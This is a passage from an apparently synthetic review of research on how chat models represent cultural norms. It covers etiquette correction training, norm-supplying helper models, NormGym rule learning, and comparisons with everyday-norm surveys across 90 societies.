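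A request makes no claim about a country's customs, so it can't be checked against a reference work. The models had evidently learned to reject departures from custom in general. Adding 4,491 requests to Llama's training data raised its compliance with requests to 100%, and nearly all its answers also mentioned the usual custom. Resistance to false norms fell by only about three percentage points when the prompt named the country, but from 80.4% to 66.6% when it didn't. All the requests were genuine and similar in form, so the test doesn't show whether the model would recognise a false claim presented as a request.

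Users who describe their own customs are a harder case. The Cultural Atlas describes common expectations in a whole country, while a user may be talking about one family, region or generation. If an Indonesian user says that her family always opens presents at the party, her account is consistent with the Atlas, and the model should accept it and help her. A tourist who has heard that all Indonesians do this needs a correction, because the tourist is relying on the model for accurate information.

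If the Indonesian user makes the claim about the whole country, the model has no way to check whether she is overgeneralising or the guidebook is out of date. The most useful answer would probably tell her what is in the guidebook, acknowledge that she may know better and help with her party. The training discouraged such an answer, since the instructions for correcting false norms ruled out presenting both behaviours as equally valid. The study's judges also gave full marks only to advice that clearly favoured the documented behaviour.

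Before this training, the models already dismissed some real customs. When a prompt stated a true norm from outside the Anglophone countries without naming the country, and the norm conflicted with the models' default, they followed it only 61% to 67% of the time. Qwen called a Saudi gesture for "come here" incorrect or even rude, then accepted it once the prompt mentioned Saudi Arabia. A model might also reject a user's description of her own community's customs if she doesn't name her country.

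A model should also defer to the user only within limits. It can accept her account of how her family handles presents, but cruelty to a guest is unacceptable whatever she says. Even when a model is right to go along with her, it should not present one family's habit as a fact about Indonesia. When the norm was false, Llama repeated it as fact in 75% of its answers, Gemma in 85% and Qwen in 58%.

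### A separate model that states the norm

Another approach leaves the model that answers the user unchanged and trains a second model to supply the relevant norms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NORMCRAFT*, using scenarios built from PACT's norms, and compared it with ordinary SFT on culturally informed answers. Qwen3.5-4B answered the questions, and the larger Qwen3.5-9B supplied the norms. For SafeWorld, a set of questions about cultural norms, the table gives the share of answers that mentioned at least one relevant norm. The other column gives accuracy on the social studies questions from Social, the school test.

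| Method | SafeWorld | Social |
|---|---|---|
| No added guidance | 52.4% | 94.0% |
| SFT on answers | 58.8% | 83.5% |
| Norms from an untrained second model | 72.7% | 94.6% |
| Norms from a trained second model | 76.8% | 97.7% |

SFT helped a little on SafeWorld but lowered the Social score by more than ten points. It had trained the model to write open-ended answers, which may have made it worse at multiple choice. On SafeWorld, the second model provided most of its benefit without any training. In a small human evaluation, an untrained second model given a few examples did slightly better than the trained one (75% against 73%).

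CultureLens suggests a weakness in this design. The answering model receives the norms as established facts, and chat models tend to follow such statements whether or not they are true, so an error by the second model would often reach the user.

### Judging a norm and keeping to it

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models' conduct rather than their advice in *NormGym*, a simulation in which a newcomer moves around places such as a café or a library. The community has a hidden rule, and anyone who breaks it gets a visible red mark. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns, so a model can't rely on manners it learned in pre-training.

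The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, then must complete new tasks with no feedback carried over between tests. A test counts as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals, such as a seat and then an exit, without ever breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 did this in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule rather than following it.

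Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Their main training method was reinforcement learning rather than SFT. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a program scored them. The training signal for answer $i$ was

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's own reward and the sum covers the other three. If one answer earns 1 and the others 0, the good answer gets a signal of 1 and each of the others gets −1/3. Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely.

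One version of the model was trained to judge whether another character's move broke the rule, which is close to a social norm judgement. Others were trained to choose a permitted action, to pick the rule from a list, or to both judge and act.

| Training | Joint success | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Picking the rule | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing an action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
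| Judging moves | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Judging and acting | 13.7% | 44.1% |

Training the model on judgement raised its accuracy in judging unfamiliar rules from 53.4% to 79.9%, but it still never completed a task without breaking the rule. Training on both skills gave the best result.

The comparison is imperfect because the models that practised acting began with SFT on successful episodes, while the one that only judged moves did not. That model still reached fewer than a quarter of its goals, so it had little chance of joint success even if it understood every rule. The sample is also small, with three tests for each of the 17 rules, so 13.7% is seven successes out of 51 and 2.0% is one.

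A fairer test would give the judgement-only model the same initial SFT, so that it could reach a seat and a door. Reaching more goals may not be enough to produce joint successes, though, since the model that practised only actions reached nearly as many goals as the best model but had just one joint success. None of the training made the models much better at learning from other characters. They hardly changed their stated beliefs about the rule after watching another character get a red mark.

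## Finished chat models against surveys in 90 societies

Researchers in Sweden have compared chat models' estimates with ratings that thousands of people gave to everyday acts, whereas the etiquette benchmarks score a model against a guidebook's account of each country. For the United States, the models came closer to the average rating than almost any single person did. Similar models greatly underestimated the differences between 90 societies and often misjudged which were stricter.

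### Estimating what Americans find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired each of 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and taking a selfie, with each of 15 situations, such as a church, a bus and a job interview. This gave 555 scenarios. There were also 555 participants, all Americans, with a balance of ages, genders, education and political views. Each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

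The models estimated the average rating that US respondents would give. Each model answered five times per scenario, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then measured how far each model's estimates and each participant's own ratings were from the real averages.

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
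| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5's estimates accounted for 91% of the variation between scenarios, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was therefore slightly better at estimating how the scenarios compared with one another, but GPT-4.5's estimates had a smaller error on the rating scale.

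The models made many of the same mistakes. All four rated kissing at the movies higher than people did, by 1.5 to 3 points, and rated mumbling there lower. Three also underrated reading in church, where people were probably thinking of hymns and scripture. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. Chance errors in the human averages explain some of this, because they shift every model's error in the same direction, but the averages' typical standard error of 0.32 points would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. Most of the overlap must have another cause, such as similar training text, so checking one chat model's advice against another's is less reassuring than it seems.

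### Why an average favours the model

Suppose five people rate eating on a bus at 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The average is 6, and the ratings differ from it by 1.6 points on average. A model that estimates 6.5 is off by only 0.5. The person who answered 6 did better on this scenario, but to beat the model overall, that person's opinions would need to be close to the average on most of the 50 scenarios. Someone with unusual views gets a large error even if she can predict perfectly what other people think, because she gave her own opinion rather than a prediction.

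Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ. They argue that a rating of appropriateness reflects a person's estimate of a shared standard more than their own taste. This is partly right, but a person who finds the standard too strict can reasonably rate an act higher than most people would. A fair comparison would ask people to guess the average as well. The study is good evidence that chat models can closely estimate average American ratings, which is useful to anyone wondering how others will judge an act. It is much weaker evidence that the models understand American norms better than Americans do.

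### The same task for 90 societies

The human data for other countries come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, described in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in ten situations, for a total of 150 scenarios such as singing on a bus or arguing at a funeral. They used a six-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −2.5 to 2.5.

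The samples do not represent whole populations, since 70% of the respondents in the average society were students. But their answers on belief in God, gender equality and personal freedom correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys, so the data probably capture real differences between societies, though imperfectly.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, had GPT-5 estimate the average rating of every scenario in every society five times. Based on two patterns in the results, they predicted that models' estimates would differ less between societies than the survey averages do, and that models would identify differences between societies better for behaviours that people consider vulgar. They preregistered these predictions, recording them and the planned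 tests before collecting more data. Both predictions held for all three further models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Compression and the cross-cultural correlation

A model can get the size of the differences between societies wrong, or the pattern, or both. Eriksson and colleagues measure the two separately for each scenario $s$ and then average over the 150 scenarios:

$$\text{compression}_s=\frac{\mathrm{SD}_c(m_{s,c})}{\mathrm{SD}_c(h_{s,c})},\qquad r_s=\mathrm{corr}_c(m_{s,c},\,h_{s,c})$$

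Here $h_{s,c}$ is the average survey rating in society $c$, $m_{s,c}$ is the model's estimate of it, and SD is the standard deviation across societies. A compression ratio of 1 means the model's estimates vary as much as the survey averages, and a ratio below 1 means they vary less. The cross-cultural correlation $r_s$ is high when the model identifies which societies are more and less accepting of the act.

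The following ratings of singing on a bus, by four societies and three models, are invented.

| | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Society B | −0.5 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Society C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Society D | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Compression ratio | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
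| Correlation with survey | | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Model 1 ranks the societies perfectly but halves every difference between them. Model 2 produces differences of the right size but assigns most of them to the wrong societies. Model 3's correlation with the survey is 0.2. This is the sum of the products of its estimates and the survey ratings, 1.125 − 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.375 = 0.5, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, $\sqrt{5\times1.25}=2.5$. The calculation doesn't need to subtract the averages first because each column averages zero.

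The real models were most like Model 3.

| Model | Compression ratio | Cross-cultural correlation | Correlation within a society | Respondents it beat, average society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

Sampling error in the survey does not explain these results. With a correction for it, the compression ratios were between 0.47 and 0.54. The correlations, which Eriksson and colleagues also corrected for inconsistency in the models' repeated answers, rose only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The models do not compress all differences. Within a society, their ratings of different scenarios, such as laughing at a party and laughing at a funeral, spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's, even though the models understate how much societies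 differ on the same scenario.

A low compression ratio can be appropriate, because a forecaster with little information about each society should keep the estimates close together. Squared error is lowest when the ratio equals the correlation. GPT-5's correlation is 0.27 but its ratio is 0.49, so these averages suggest that it separates societies in a typical scenario more than its information justifies. The weak correlations are therefore a more serious finding than the low ratios, since stretching the estimates to vary as much as the survey would make many of them less accurate.

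GPT-5 beat 99.1% of Americans in the earlier study, but here it beat 55% of respondents in the average society (range 5% to 94%). Even its best result here is below the American one, so the difference can't come entirely from a lack of information about other countries. The two studies also used different scenarios, scales and samples. All four models rated acts as less appropriate than people did, GPT-5.4 by as much as 0.64 points. A bias that large would put it behind many respondents regardless of what it had learned about their society. The table can't reliably show which model is best, because GPT-5 and Gemini reasoned before answering while GPT-5.4 and Claude did not.

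### Kissing, talking and reading the newspaper

GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models ranked the 15 behaviours in much the same order.

Eriksson and colleagues used a survey question to find out what the better-predicted behaviours had in common. Respondents had said what someone who disapproved of an act would consider its main problem, such as that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. The larger the share who said "vulgar", the better the models identified which societies were stricter. The correlation was between 0.48 and 0.54 after adjustment for how much societies really differed on each scenario. The share who said "inconsiderate" had almost no relationship with how well the models did.

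People write far more about where couples may kiss in public than about where it is odd to read a newspaper, which may be why the models learned more about kissing. Eriksson and colleagues consider this explanation provisional because it depends on only 15 behaviours. If it is right, a traveller can trust a chat model's advice about public affection more than its advice about talking on the bus.

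Models did even worse at estimating change. Researchers had surveyed 26 of the societies on 120 of the scenarios two decades earlier, so Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the ratings from that time. GPT-5's estimated changes correlated at 0.24 with the measured ones. Without the ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones, the correlation fell to −0.08. Only Gemini's estimates still correlated clearly with the measured changes without those scenarios, at 0.35.

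### Are richer societies easier to predict?

The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies. Error correlated with the United Nations' Human Development Index at −0.52 to −0.77, after removing each society's overall tendency to give higher or lower ratings than the model.

Most of this relationship disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for how unusual a society's pattern of ratings was and how widely its ratings spread across scenarios. A small association with development remained for GPT-5 and Gemini, but for GPT-5.4 and Claude they could not distinguish any association from chance. The models' ratings spread widely, so they fit best where people's ratings do too. More developed societies tend to have wide spreads, which makes the influences of development and spread hard to separate.

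Data quality may also contribute. The share of respondents who passed the survey's attention check varied widely between societies, and careless answers pull a society's average ratings towards one another. The models would then fit that society worse even if they had learned its norms well.

Another analysis in the study measures how much of each society's departure from the worldwide average for a scenario the models reproduce, where 1 would be all of it and 0 none. The figure was between 0.18 and 0.29 for the West, a group that includes all of Europe, and between 0.26 and 0.44 for Asia. It was highest for Asia in all four models. Smaller errors in the West are therefore poor evidence that models have learned more about what sets Western societies apart. The same caution applies to the gaps between cultural zones on NormAd.

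### Asking in the local language

A prompt in English might fail to bring out what a model has learned from text in other languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the task for 16 societies and 30 scenarios in the languages of the original survey. This raised the cross-cultural correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 and recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing variation.

Variation increased most in Claude Opus 4.6, whose compression ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Much of the added variation may come from the languages themselves, since a model can use a rating scale differently in Turkish than in German, whichever society it is rating. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four languages, using a society's own language made the differences match the survey better in two models but not in the other two.

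The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia is better controlled because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the measured differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

The language of a prompt can also shift different models' advice in opposite directions. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, to three chat models on behalf of users from ten countries. When the prompt stated the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's more individualist, with no clear change in GPT-5.4's. The shifts were only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

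### The default society

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, these ratings were closest to those the same model gave for the United States. Claude's were closest to those it gave for Australia, with the United States a close second. The average distance from the closest society was between 0.11 and 0.20 points.

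However, these default ratings reflect each model's own picture of the United States, and they did not match the ratings of Americans in the survey especially well. In a ranking of the 90 societies by how close their survey ratings were to each model's defaults, the United States came between 4th and 24th. An American user who names no country may therefore get advice that doesn't fit American norms particularly well, and a user elsewhere gets the same advice.

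### Why EvalMORAAL reports a correlation of 0.90

These weak results seem to contradict *EvalMORAAL*, in which Mohammadi and colleagues compared 20 chat models with national moral surveys. Claude 3 Opus's ratings had a correlation of 0.903 with the World Values Survey, GPT-4o's had 0.890, and even the weakest model's had 0.666.

The difference is mostly in what each correlation covers. Mohammadi and colleagues pooled all 1,045 combinations of 55 countries and 19 topics, so differences between topics can raise the correlation, as they did for GPT-3 in Ramezani and Xu's study.

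Consider a model that ignores the country and always gives each topic's worldwide average. Let $V_T$ be the variance of the survey scores between topics and $V_C$ the variance between countries within topics. The covariance between the model's ratings and the survey is $V_T$, which is also the variance of the model's ratings, so the pooled correlation is

$$r=\frac{V_T}{\sqrt{V_T}\,\sqrt{V_T+V_C}}=\sqrt{\frac{V_T}{V_T+V_C}}$$

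If topics accounted for 80% of the variance (a made-up figure), this model would score 0.89 without distinguishing between countries, and its compression ratio would be 0.

In Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms, the closest counterpart to EvalMORAAL's figure is the correlation across scenarios within a society, which was 0.83 to 0.87. The same estimates had correlations across societies of 0.23 to 0.33. The two studies largely agree that chat models can predict which acts people condemn most, but only Eriksson and colleagues report how well the models predict where people condemn a given act most.

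EvalMORAAL's average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest, which may also mean that models order the topics less well outside the West. There is a similar but smaller gap for everyday norms, with correlations within a society of 0.86 to 0.91 in the West and 0.76 to 0.79 in Africa.

Subject matter could also make a difference. Models identified cultural differences best for everyday acts that people find vulgar, and the World Values Survey asks about homosexuality, casual sex and prostitution. The models' cross-cultural correlations on these topics may well exceed 0.33. Mohammadi and colleagues could check this with their existing data by correlating the ratings with the survey across the 55 countries, one topic at a time.

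### Moral distances between countries

Both of those studies asked models to predict or describe a country's judgement. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini for its own judgements and changed only the language. Its 13 questions about what is justifiable used the exact wording of the World Values Survey or the European Values Study in each country. Where a country's survey used several languages, the study weighted the answers by each language's share of the questionnaires.

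They then calculated a moral distance between every two countries, $a$ and $b$, once from the surveys and once from the model's answers:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(v_{a,i}-v_{b,i}\big)^2}$$

Here $v_{a,i}$ is country $a$'s average answer to question $i$, on the 1-to-10 scale, and $n$ is the number of questions the two countries share. If two countries' averages differ by 3 points on one question and are the same on two others, their distance is $\sqrt{9/3}=1.7$.

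The distances shrank mainly between WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest of the world. Distances within each of the two groups stayed about the same or grew slightly. The model's answers on tax cheating, bribery and similar offences varied little between countries, because they condemned the act in nearly every language. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's do.

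Part of the shrinkage comes from the study's design. The answers for Mexico and Spain are nearly identical because both used Spanish, and Kenya's answers are 86% English. The distance between Kenya and Britain would have shrunk even if the model had perfectly reproduced the typical views of each language's speakers. The result still describes a real situation, even where it is weak evidence of what the model has learned, because a Kenyan may write to a chatbot in English without mentioning Kenya.

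The study covers one small, older model. It complements the work on everyday norms by suggesting that compression can close the gap between the West and elsewhere while leaving other differences in place.

### A test that could link compression to tuning

The studies of everyday norms, EvalMORAAL and the study of moral distances tested only finished chat models, with no base models for comparison, so their results cannot show that tuning causes compression. Pre-training might be the cause, if the text contains little about how bus passengers behave in most societies. Eriksson and colleagues leave open whether the models lack the information or the prompts fail to bring it out.

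Ziaei comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, finding that the spread halved after SFT in the Tulu 3 models. After the last training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the spread was 0.60 of the human level, compared with 0.71 for Meta's chat version of the same Llama base model. But this is the spread among people within a country, which also fell after fine-tuning on survey answers. A model could understate the differences among Nigerians and among Germans and still reproduce the real difference between the two countries.

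Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, did examine preference optimisation, by having models predict how groups in 59 countries answered the World Values Survey. They measured how evenly accuracy was spread across countries by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. Models predicted answers from richer countries more accurately, and preference optimisation did not systematically improve accuracy or evenness. This does not measure compression either, because a model can be equally accurate for two countries whether or not it tells them apart.

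A first check would take very little work. Averaging Ziaei's existing predictions about homosexuality and wife-beating by country at each training stage would show whether the gaps between the 12 countries narrowed along with the spread within each country.

A proper test would give one base model and every checkpoint made from it all 150 scenarios for all 90 societies. Llama 3.1 70B and the Tulu 3 models are suitable because the SFT and preference optimisation stages are available separately. Each prompt would begin with the same few solved examples, from scenarios outside the test, so that the base model could use the scale. At every stage, the researchers would average the six scale points, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Using only the most probable point could exaggerate compression, just as greedy decoding exaggerates the loss of diversity after survey training.

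Erratic answers can also distort the results. A base model that answered almost at random would appear to find large differences between societies, and tuning would appear to shrink them. Running the test twice with different solved examples would solve this problem, because the covariance between the two runs keeps only the variation they share. Eriksson and colleagues used this method when they compared languages.

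If the base model's compression ratio were already about 0.47, pre-training or the prompt would be the more likely cause of the compression. If the ratio fell during SFT while the cross-cultural correlation stayed the same, tuning would have shrunk differences the model had learned, and rescaling its estimates could restore them. If both fell, tuning would have made the differences harder to recover, and repeating the test after SFT on several datasets would show whether the choice of examples was responsible.
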